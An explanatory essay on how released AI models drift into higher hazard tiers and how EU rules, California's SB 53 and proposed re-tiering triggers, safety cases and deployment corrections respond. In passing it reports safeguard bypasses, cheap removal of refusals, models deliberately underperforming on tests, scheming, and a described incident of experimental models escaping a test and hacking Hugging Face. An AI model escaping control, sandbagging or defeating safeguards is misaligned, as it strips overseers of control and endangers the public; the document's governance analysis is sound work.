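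Suppose an outsider publishes a toolkit that helps models with biological weapons as much as Incalmo helped them with hacking. Anthropic's 2025 policy would probably have required the company to test an affected model within about six months, using tools a realistic attacker could obtain. Its 2026 policy would require the company to discuss the model in the next Risk Report, but would let it rely on old test results. OpenAI would review its model only if staff noticed the toolkit and decided it mattered, because the company would have changed nothing about its deployment. Google DeepMind would have no new version to assess, and if it had since released a more capable model, its commitment to reassess the older one would already have ended.

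## Legal rules for modified models in the EU and California

The EU and California both have laws that deal with AI models that change after release. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California passed SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, in September 2025. A company can't drop a legal duty as easily as a promise in its own safety policy, such as the six-month retesting clause that Anthropic dropped.

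The EU's Code of Practice sets out when the original developer should reassess a model. A separate guideline covers when someone else who modifies the model takes on a developer's legal duties.

### When a developer must reassess its model

The AI Act calls the most advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as the model is in use. Companies can meet this duty by signing and following the Code. Those that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may also ask them more questions, including about changes to their models.

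The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, combines light tests with full assessments. Companies run the light tests, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, run-time compute or affordances. For example, a company might repeat a hacking test every three months, whenever it doubles the number of tokens a customer can use on a task, and whenever it gives the model a new tool. If the results are worrying, it tests more widely or carries out a full assessment.

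Run-time compute and affordances are useful additions to the list because they can change while the weights stay the same. A trigger based only on training compute would miss the large gains on hacking tasks that the AI Security Institute found when it raised the token budget.

In a full assessment, the company identifies the severe risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds protections and starts again. It must do this before release. Under Measure 7.6, it must do so again if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code gives five examples:

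- A condition has come true that the company had itself listed as one that would defeat its case.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more run-time compute.
- People use the model, or build it into other software, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
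- Better testing methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Together these cover all four ways a tier can be wrong: a poor first test, a change in the surrounding system, a change in the weights, and a change in the safeguards or the outside world. New jailbreaks aren't on the list, but a company's case for safety usually depends partly on its safeguards, so a serious bypass would weaken that case.

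Suppose again that an outsider publishes a toolkit that makes models much more useful for building biological weapons. A company that follows the Code would probably have to reassess an affected model, because the toolkit makes its old test results unreliable. This duty begins only when the company becomes aware of the problem, and the Code then allows it "a reasonable amount of time". The rule is stricter when the company makes the change itself. For example, if the company plans to connect a chatbot to the web and let it run code, and the change is material, it must complete the new assessment first.

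The company is the first to judge what is material, much as Boeing judged whether its expansion of MCAS needed a new safety assessment. The Code reduces this weakness by involving outsiders. Companies must monitor released models, for example by watching public forums and software repositories or by paying people who report flaws. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one already judged safe. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

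### Versions with different tools

Under the Code, one model may have many versions, including versions fine-tuned for different purposes, given different tools or protected by different safeguards. A risk assessment must cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, would be two versions of one model.

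This partly solves the problem that an AI model's hazard tier is based on fixed functions, because a model with a new browser counts as a new version, which the company has to consider.

The definition leaves unclear whether software built by outsiders also creates a new version. The Code covers such software mainly through its standard for elicitation. Testers must at least match the methods available to people who might misuse the model. They must also match the tools and scaffolding that people are likely to use with it. This includes tools and scaffolding already used with similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out similar use. Testing a model's hacking ability with only a bare prompt would not meet this standard if attackers could use a toolkit like Incalmo.

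### Six-monthly reports

For models among its most capable on the market, a company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The update requires a full assessment, although the company can reuse any parts that are still valid. The Code exempts a model in three cases:

- Its capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
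- The model is as safe as, or safer than, a reference model for every risk the company has identified.

The exemption for unchanged models could defeat the purpose of the reports. If the weights, tools and token limits are the same, a company could argue that the model's capabilities haven't changed and so avoid a report, even though outsiders have learned to get much more out of the model. The Code offers some support for the opposite reading. It defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained", and it tells companies to interpret its rules in light of their purpose.

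Older models can also drop out of the six-monthly cycle. Once a company releases several better models, an old one may no longer be among its most capable, even if many people still use it. The company would still have a general duty to reassess the old model, but no fixed date for doing so.

The exemption for safer models can spread an error from one model to others. To use it, a company compares its model's scores on light tests with those of a reference model that has passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. If new scaffolding later shows that the reference model was more dangerous than people thought, every model cleared by comparison with it may also be in the wrong tier. Each company that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped. This is a sensible remedy, but six months is a long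 time if the danger is serious.

Developers object to fixed intervals mainly because deadlines can make testing worse. Anthropic lengthened its own interval for this reason. Deadlines also take up testers' time when nothing important has changed.

The Code partly answers this objection by letting companies reuse valid results and skip reports on unchanged models. It also suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which leaves most of a six-month period free for other work. The better reply is that a rule based on events works only if someone notices the event. Ten small improvements in prompting and scaffolding might add up to a large gain even if none seemed material alone, and a fixed date makes the company check their combined effect.

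### The safety margin and recall

The Code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that takes into account:

- improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment
- the chance that testers failed to bring out its full ability, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past
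- the chance that people will get around its safeguards

Under the Code, the company chooses the size of the margin and explains it to the AI Office, which could reject a weak explanation but has no set number to enforce. A single figure for every model would have been hard to justify because the data on later gains are so poor. The reference to past accuracy is useful because it gives companies a reason to record forecasts and check them later, as Anthropic's old policy required.

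If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections and assess it again. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. A recall can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the safety margin at release matters much more for such models.

### When an outsider becomes responsible

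The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's own changes differently from an outsider's. A model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that even large changes by the original developer never create a new model.

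The developer must still keep its documentation up to date and assess the model's risks. Under the Code, a material change requires a new assessment, however little compute the developer used.

The amount of compute matters much more for outsiders who change a model, whom the guidelines call downstream modifiers. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties for it, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than one third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

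Suppose a model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The line is then:

6 × 10²⁵ / 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

An outsider who fine-tunes the model with 0.1% of the original compute uses 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1/300 of the threshold. Many of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied used no more compute than this. Even fine-tuning with 10% of the original compute would use 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold.

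Outsiders often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, and the model has systemic risk, the Commission sets the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, that is one sixth of the usual threshold. An outsider who fine-tuned the model with 10% of the original compute would therefore become a provider if the original figure was unknown, but not if the developer had published it. The 0.1% fine-tuning would still be about 55 times below the lower threshold.

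A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

### What the one-third rule misses

The rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, and the Commission did not design it to detect every increase in danger. The guidelines give three reasons for the threshold. A modification this large probably changes the model enough that regulators and customers need new documentation. It probably also uses a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. And the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on systemic risk.

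The last reason implies that outsiders should answer for very expensive changes, while the original developer should anticipate what people can do cheaply. OpenAI tried to do this with its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. The Code supports this by requiring safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model.

The division fails if the developer doesn't anticipate a change that takes little compute, because training compute is a poor measure of added danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, and better prompts, tools and scaffolding need no training.

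The Commission's method of counting compute leaves another gap. An outsider can fine-tune a model on answers generated by a much stronger one. For a model with systemic risk, the outsider must count the compute used to generate those answers if they are not public, but not the compute used to train the stronger model, even though much of the benefit comes from that training. Modifications can also build on each other. If five outsiders in turn each added training worth 10% of the original compute, the total would be 50%, well above the one-third threshold, but each outsider would be below it if the Commission judged their changes separately.

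In principle, the European Commission could still hold someone responsible for a dangerous modification that used little compute, because the one-third figure is only an indicator of significant change and the guidelines are not legally binding. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* treats the figure as the test, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed one third. A start-up that read this would reasonably assume that ordinary fine-tuning brings none of a provider's duties.

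### The case for a high line

The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. A spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models. If the threshold were 0.1%, a hospital that fine-tuned a model to summarise its records might have to meet rules meant for AI developers. The AI Office would also have to deal with many more companies, most of them harmless.

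A lower threshold wouldn't do much about criminals either, since someone who fine-tunes a model to build weapons won't notify the Commission. It would mainly affect honest companies, some of which matter for safety. The biology start-up in METR's example publishes its retrained model, and it would probably follow a rule that applied to it. A rule based on the purpose of the training could cover the start-up without covering the hospital. The FDA's similar rule on remanufacturers of medical devices depends on how a change affects the device, not on what the change cost.

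The Commission expects few current modifications to exceed the one-third threshold. It calls the criterion forward-looking and may change it as the technology and the market develop.

California considered a different approach in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a fine-tuned version would have counted as a separate model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. With less, it would have remained a derivative of the original, and the original developer's safety plan would have had to address the risks of modifications after training. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that developers would also have had to take steps to prevent others from misusing their models.

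A fixed line like SB 1047's becomes relatively stricter as models grow. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, the EU's line would be about 3.3 × 10²⁶, eleven times higher than SB 1047's. Fine-tuning that model with 0.1% of its training compute would take 10²⁴ operations and fall below both. More importantly, SB 1047, unlike the EU rules, clearly left the original developer responsible for changes that used little compute. This would have given developers a strong reason to test what others could do with their models. It would also have made open-weight releases legally risky, because a developer can't control what people do with a downloaded copy.

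### California's SB 53

Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers to publish information about these models but, as Latham & Watkins notes, does not make them liable for what others do with the models.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law largely leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to developers, so a company could include new tools or larger token budgets in its definition, or leave them out. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether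 a modification is large enough to require a new report, which lets outsiders read and criticise their definitions.

The 10²⁶ threshold includes compute from fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The model in the earlier example, trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would become a frontier model only after more than 4 × 10²⁵ operations of further training. An outsider who added just over 2 × 10²⁵ operations would become a provider in the EU, but the resulting model would still be below SB 53's threshold.

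Counting training compute cumulatively prevents a developer from avoiding the law by splitting its training into stages. It doesn't address tier drift in a smaller model, because run-time compute, tools and scaffolding don't count. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators replaced this power with an annual report to the Legislature in which the state's technology department recommends changes.

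The European Commission has more freedom. It can change the compute threshold without a new law, and it can place a smaller model in the systemic-risk class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do the latter on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This is the closest thing in either place to a legal power to move a released model into a higher tier. But the standard for capabilities or impact rises as the most advanced models improve, so an old model might never meet it, even if people were getting increasingly dangerous results from it.

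The table applies the rules to a model that is already on the market and large enough for both laws.

| Change | EU Code (original developer) | EU one-third rule (outsider) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a web browser | Full assessment before launch, if the change is material | Does not apply | New report, if the developer considers the model substantially modified |
| An outsider publishes a better toolkit | Reassessment once the developer knows, if the toolkit undermines its case | Does not apply | No new report |
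| An outsider fine-tunes the model at 0.1% of its original compute | Reassessment once the developer knows, if the result undermines its case | Outsider takes on no duties | No new report from the original developer |
| An outsider retrains the model with 40% of its original compute | Reassessment once the developer knows, if the result undermines its case | Outsider becomes a provider | No new report from the original developer |
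| Someone finds a way around the safeguards | Reassessment, if the bypass is serious enough | Does not apply | No new report |

### Enforcement by late 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test models, require a company to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline is unfortunate for detecting tier drift, because these models' first tests are the oldest.

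The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The requests went to more than 30 companies, the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). On September 11, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a fine, a recall or an order to reassess a modified model, so it is still unclear how strictly the Commission will interpret words like "material".

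The AI Office may also lack the staff to check companies' judgements. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's safety unit. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the office. Without such a person, the office is likely to learn about a powerful new scaffold only if a company or an outside researcher reports it.

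Regulators depend heavily on companies for information, as an incident in July showed. Experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

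SB 53 did not cover the attack, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered that omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. SB 53's reporting rule for modified models applies only when a developer deploys one, so it would not have required a report on these experimental versions.

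Even for released models, California has few ways to check what companies report. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes the law as a critical first step that can give governments better evidence about AI risks, but recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation. The state is still working out how to implement the law, including how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be. That decision matters beyond California because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

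## What a re-tiering trigger could look like

The laws in the EU and California largely leave companies to judge which changes to a model are "material" or "substantial". A re-tiering trigger would settle part of that question in advance. It is a condition, such as a date, a test score or a new tool, that requires the developer to review a released model's tier as soon as the condition is met. The review might confirm the old tier.

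Experts have not agreed on what should trigger re-tiering. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of AI developers. They point out that financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but nobody has settled how large a change in an AI model's capability should prompt a review of its certificate.

### Six kinds of trigger

In the table, "delay" means the time between a model becoming more dangerous and the start of a review.

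| Trigger | Who can observe it | Delay | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Anyone | Up to a full interval | Reviews when nothing has changed | Sudden gains between reviews |
| Compute spent on changes | Whoever does the training | None, if they count it before release | Large training runs that add no dangerous ability | Cheap fine-tuning, prompts, tools and scaffolding |
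| A measured score | Whoever can run the test properly | Up to the next test | Measurement error | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| A new affordance or form of access | The developer, for its own product | None, if the review comes before launch | Minor product changes | Tools that outsiders add |
| An incident or outside finding | Victims, researchers, customers or the developer | Until someone notices and reports it | Findings that sound worse than they are | Misuse that nobody notices |
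| A general advance in elicitation | Anyone who follows published work | Until someone tries the method on the model | Methods that don't suit the model | Methods that attackers keep private |

Elapsed time is the only one of these triggers that works when nobody has noticed a change. Anthropic's old six-month clause had this advantage. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes setting the interval by how fast each kind of evidence goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues would check a company's governance and security once or twice a year, but monitor its products' behaviour continuously. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, says that relying on a fixed schedule alone leads people to update too rarely when conditions change fast and to waste effort when they don't.

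Compute is easy to count, but it works better as a rough screen than as a measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals takes so little compute. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes letting models below a set amount of training compute skip the dangerous-capability tests, unless they have a relevant speciality such as biological sequences. For a released model, the exception for specialised models would have to cover any fine-tuning on a dangerous subject, however little compute it took.

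A measured score is the most direct trigger, but it has to be measured consistently. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an agent in commercial use and found that changes in who reviewed its work had hidden an improvement. Developers may also tune a model to a fixed set of tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, though they don't expect this to fully solve the problem.

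Outsiders often can't even tell which model they are testing. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Six of the nine companies also had terms that ban benchmarking or could discourage it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of a change. In both cases where the researchers could check a company's stated notice period, the company had not kept to it.

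The identification problem is solvable. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version hasn't changed.

A new affordance is the easiest change for a developer to catch in time. A company that connects its chatbot to the web knows it is doing so and can finish the review before launch. But companies change their products so often that a full review each time would be impractical. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose that developers log every change to their system prompts, tools, classifiers or computing budgets, but update their documentation only if the model's behaviour drifts past a set limit. Developers would repeat the full evaluation only if capability or refusals shifted substantially or a new dangerous ability appeared. The numerical limits in the proposal are only illustrations.

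Some changes never appear in a release log. The performance of the agent in *Reliability of AI Agents* changed between recorded releases as well as at them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes one way this could happen. A coding agent writes itself a debugging script, keeps it, and can then check repairs it could not check before. The authors argue that an agent could extend its own scaffolding this way while its weights stay fixed, and that developers mostly schedule reassessments around training. This is still a hypothesis. They designed an experiment that would hold the model fixed and add scaffolding one piece at a time, but have not run it.

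Incidents provide strong evidence, but it is hard to predict how long they will take to come to light. Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards two days after the model's release, while Anthropic took about seven months to discover an incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A quick comparison with weaker models, like the one Anthropic made after Amazon's report, can help identify false alarms.

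A general advance in elicitation is the hardest trigger to define. When someone publishes a better attack toolkit, many old models become more capable that day. OpenAI promises to follow such advances but names no condition that would require a retest. A developer could make this promise measurable by keeping a few old models as references and trying each promising method on them. If a method raised a reference model's score by more than the test's margin of error, the developer would retest every released model that could use it. The references should include both strong and weak models because some methods, like Naptime, help only models good enough to use them.

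These triggers work best together. A developer could review its own changes before launch, respond at once to a serious incident or a proven new method, and schedule a review on a fixed date in case a change goes unnoticed. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI governance documents, in which each document would list the events that end its validity, a fixed expiry date, and the person who must start the renewal. The paper bases this on DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which a change ends an approval unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds. If hazard tiers worked this way, a developer that skipped a review would have to treat its model as being in the higher tier.

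### Setting the trigger score

A trigger based on a score has to be set below the tier boundary, because it takes time to discover a change and respond to it.

Suppose a model belongs in a higher tier, with stronger safeguards, once it scores 60 points on a hacking test. A developer releases a model that scores 35. As people's tools and methods improve, the score rises by 6.5 points a quarter. The test can be wrong by up to 5 points. The developer repeats it at the end of each quarter, using the latest methods, and needs another quarter to build new safeguards. The trigger score is then:

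trigger = 60 − (6.5 × quarters of delay) − 5

If the developer counts only the quarter it needs to build the safeguards, the trigger is 60 − 6.5 − 5 = 48.5. If it also counts the wait of up to a quarter between tests, the trigger is 60 − 13 − 5 = 42. The table covers the model's first year, assuming each test gives the true score.

| End of quarter | Score | With the trigger at 48.5 | With the trigger at 42 |
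|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | No action | No action |
| 2 | 48 | No action | Trigger fires |
| 3 | 54.5 | Trigger fires | New safeguards ready |
| 4 | 61 | New safeguards ready, but too late | Safeguards already in place |

A trigger set at 48.5 fails the second test by half a point. It fires in the third quarter, and the safeguards are in place about two weeks after the model crosses the boundary. A trigger set at 42 fires in the second quarter, and the safeguards are in place with 5.5 points to spare.

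The lower trigger also works in the worst case. Suppose a test gives a score just below 42 when the true figure is almost 47. By the next test, the true score is about 53.5, and the trigger fires even if the test again scores the model 5 points too low. The safeguards are in place a quarter later, as the model reaches 60.

Setting the trigger below the boundary causes more false alarms. A model whose true score is 37 could measure 42 and trigger a review when it is still more than nine months away from the boundary. More frequent testing would reduce false alarms. With monthly tests, the delay would be four months, so the trigger could rise to about 46.3.

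The gain of 6.5 points a quarter is the least reliable number in the calculation, because researchers have no dependable trend for such gains. If the true figure were 13, the trigger would be 60 − 26 − 5 = 29. The model scored 35 on release, so it would have needed the stronger safeguards from the start. A developer should therefore recalculate the trigger after every test. Google DeepMind's framework similarly allows the company to test more often or change its alert threshold if progress makes its safety buffer too small. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company only 10% for evaluation frequency, because the company did not explain what the buffer was or what determined how often it tested.

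Gains can also come all at once. Suppose that just after the first test, someone publishes a toolkit that raises the model's score from 41.5 to 61.5. The developer finds out at the second test and has safeguards ready at the end of the third quarter, so the model spends almost two quarters in the wrong tier. A separate trigger for new elicitation methods would remove most of the wait for the test, but the developer would still need a quarter to build the safeguards.

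### Corrections to a released model

Temporary restrictions can protect people while engineers build a better safeguard. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds: restricting who may use the model, limiting how often they use it, removing capabilities or features, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. If a developer can apply such a restriction within a week, the delay in the invented example falls from two quarters to one quarter and one week, and the trigger can rise from 42 to 48.

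Several of these corrections reverse a specific enhancement. A developer can disconnect a tool, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, or cap the number of requests so that an agent can't keep trying all day. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on prompts. Agent software that used to stall after a few minutes becomes useful, and people use it to run a campaign against a small country's government and to steal computer chip designs. The company restores the limit for everyone except pre-approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding more tracking.

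The paper suggests automatic restrictions where harm could spread quickly, and human decisions where the case needs careful thought. False alarms do more harm when restrictions are automatic, so automation suits small, reversible steps better than a shutdown.

Developers also need to prepare their customers for possible restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing that possibility into contracts and arranging a fallback, such as a weaker model or a human operator. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers had only hours to make other arrangements.

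### Safety arguments that stay current

After a trigger fires, someone has to work out which earlier findings still hold. This is easier if the developer has a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the idea of a dynamic safety case, which engineers update throughout the system's life.

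The same paper describes UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which requires safety performance indicators. These are measurements that could show a claim is no longer true. A developer might claim that its model can't break into a simulated company network without human help. The indicator would be the model's success rate on that simulation with the best tools available. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), also about automated vehicles, says the safety argument must never be invalid while the vehicles are in use. An indicator therefore needs a warning level that leaves time to act, like the trigger of 42.

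In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapt dynamic safety cases to AI systems that change often. After each update, the developer would show that it had followed its procedure for changes, including a way to reverse them. It would also show that the new version was no less safe than the previous one and that the indicators were within limits it had set beforehand.

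Comparing each new version only with the previous one can hide a gradual change if each step is smaller than the test's error. Comparing each new version with the last fully assessed one, as Anthropic's old policy did, avoids this. Lee and colleagues included a case study of a government system for evaluating tenders, but the case study used a different part of their method.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to decide which evidence to replace. Each test result would have an expiry date and a record of the exact configuration tested and everything the result depended on. After a change, only the affected results would lapse. For example, a developer that connected its chatbot to the web would have to repeat hacking tests done without a browser, but could keep the results of its inspection of how it guards the model's weights. Srivastava has not tested the scheme in practice.

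A safety case can also specify when it stops being valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers want developers to justify how long such an argument will remain valid and state what behaviour would invalidate it. They note that Google DeepMind is working to give its models some of the abilities that would undermine the argument. Hazard tiers have the same problem, because customers want models that write better code and work alone for longer, and both abilities also help with hacking.

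Brundage and colleagues propose showing the current status of these arguments through "live certification". Each certificate would specify the model version, safeguards and form of access it covers. A material change would automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until someone completed a review. Live certification would require automated monitoring because AI systems may change much more often than other regulated products.

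### Matching the review to the change

The main objection to frequent triggers is the cost of testing. Running 300 hacking tasks ten times each would cost about $30,000 per model, at the AI Security Institute's average of about $10 an attempt. A large developer could pay that every quarter, but a small research group might not be able to. Expert time is harder to get, as Anthropic found with its three-month deadline.

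Developers can do less retesting after smaller changes. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval, would generally let a model stay in use after a change while testers repeat a representative sample of the evaluations, depending on how significant the change is. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that the amount of retesting should reflect the stakes, how little testers know about the change, and how broad a claim the developer wants to make. Testers can often reuse their tasks and scoring methods, so a second assessment can take less work than the first.

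The Frontier Model Forum's report gives an idea of the possible savings. Automated comparisons with an earlier model take days. Tests of the skills an attacker would need take a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating most of an attack, for example by asking novices to carry out the steps with and without a model, is so expensive that the Forum suggests doing it periodically to estimate overall risk, not for every model.

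The access that outside evaluators need can vary too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. For a minor update, evaluators might only send prompts and read the answers. For a significant jump in capability, they would also see some of the model's internal workings. For a step change, or when the release decision depends on their results, they would get full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model.

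A developer could also get some changes approved in advance, as makers of medical devices do under the FDA's change plans. A plan might allow a budget of up to 50 million tokens and a browser limited to certain websites, as long as the model scored below 42 on the hacking test with both. Letting the model run code would fall outside the plan and require a new review. The plan would not cover tools that outsiders build, so the developer would still need to test the model with the best of them.

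The weakness of any scaled review is that someone must judge the size of a change before testing it, as Boeing did with MCAS. It is safer to run the same short test after every change and use the result to decide how much more testing to do. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an unexpectedly low score may also justify further testing, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

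### Defenders, and moving down a tier

Moving a model to a higher tier can hurt people who use it for protection, such as the security teams that lost access to Fable 5. A developer could avoid some of this harm by keeping a list of approved users who can retain access when it restricts the model for others, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

Attackers could hack into the accounts of customers on such a list. In another of their scenarios, a company considers letting approved customers keep a model but withdraws it completely because of this risk. Lists also tend to favour large organisations that a developer already knows. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the model just as much but have no easy way to prove it. A developer should therefore set up a quick application process before it needs the list.

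Models should also be able to move down a tier, either because an earlier test scored them too high or because the risk has fallen. These reasons need different evidence, and a single low score isn't enough. In the invented example, a model with a true score of 44 could score 39 on one test, below the trigger of 42. The developer could require two low results in a row and an explanation of why the earlier result was higher.

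If the problem was a failed safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues suggest repairing it, testing the repair, possibly having outsiders certify the result, and then restoring service. A developer or regulator should publish the conditions for moving a model down a tier at the same time as the trigger for moving it up. Anthropic had no such published standard to meet when it was trying to bring back Fable 5.

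### Open weights and models that learn in use

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because developers mostly can't enforce restrictions on them. In the invented example, the delay would last as long as people keep using the model. If they use it for one year, the score at release can be at most 60 − (6.5 × 4) − 5 = 29, so the model that scored 35 would fail. For two years, the limit would be 3. These limits are probably too strict over long periods, because an old model may benefit less and less from new methods. But they show why an open-weight release needs a much larger safety margin.

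A re-tiering trigger can still be useful after an open-weight release. Many people use these models through hosting companies instead of running them on their own machines. Together AI and Groq, for example, both offer gpt-oss-120b. If its tier rose, hosts could add filters, limit use or stop offering it. These steps would not affect private copies, but they would make misuse harder for people without the hardware to run the model themselves. Defenders would also be warned, and the developer could use the new tier when planning its next release.

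Developers now usually fix a model's weights before testing and releasing it. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing during use, so there might be no distinct new version to trigger a review. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that talks to many security researchers and gradually learns more about exploiting software. Users also object, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request. If the assistant learns from what satisfies them, it may start refusing less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

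In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that continual learning had not yet reached the most advanced models at scale. It suggested that developers log what a model learns, keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that change, and set a limit on how far the model may drift before an automatic retest. The limit should apply to the model's behaviour as well as its weights, because a small amount of training can remove a model's refusals.

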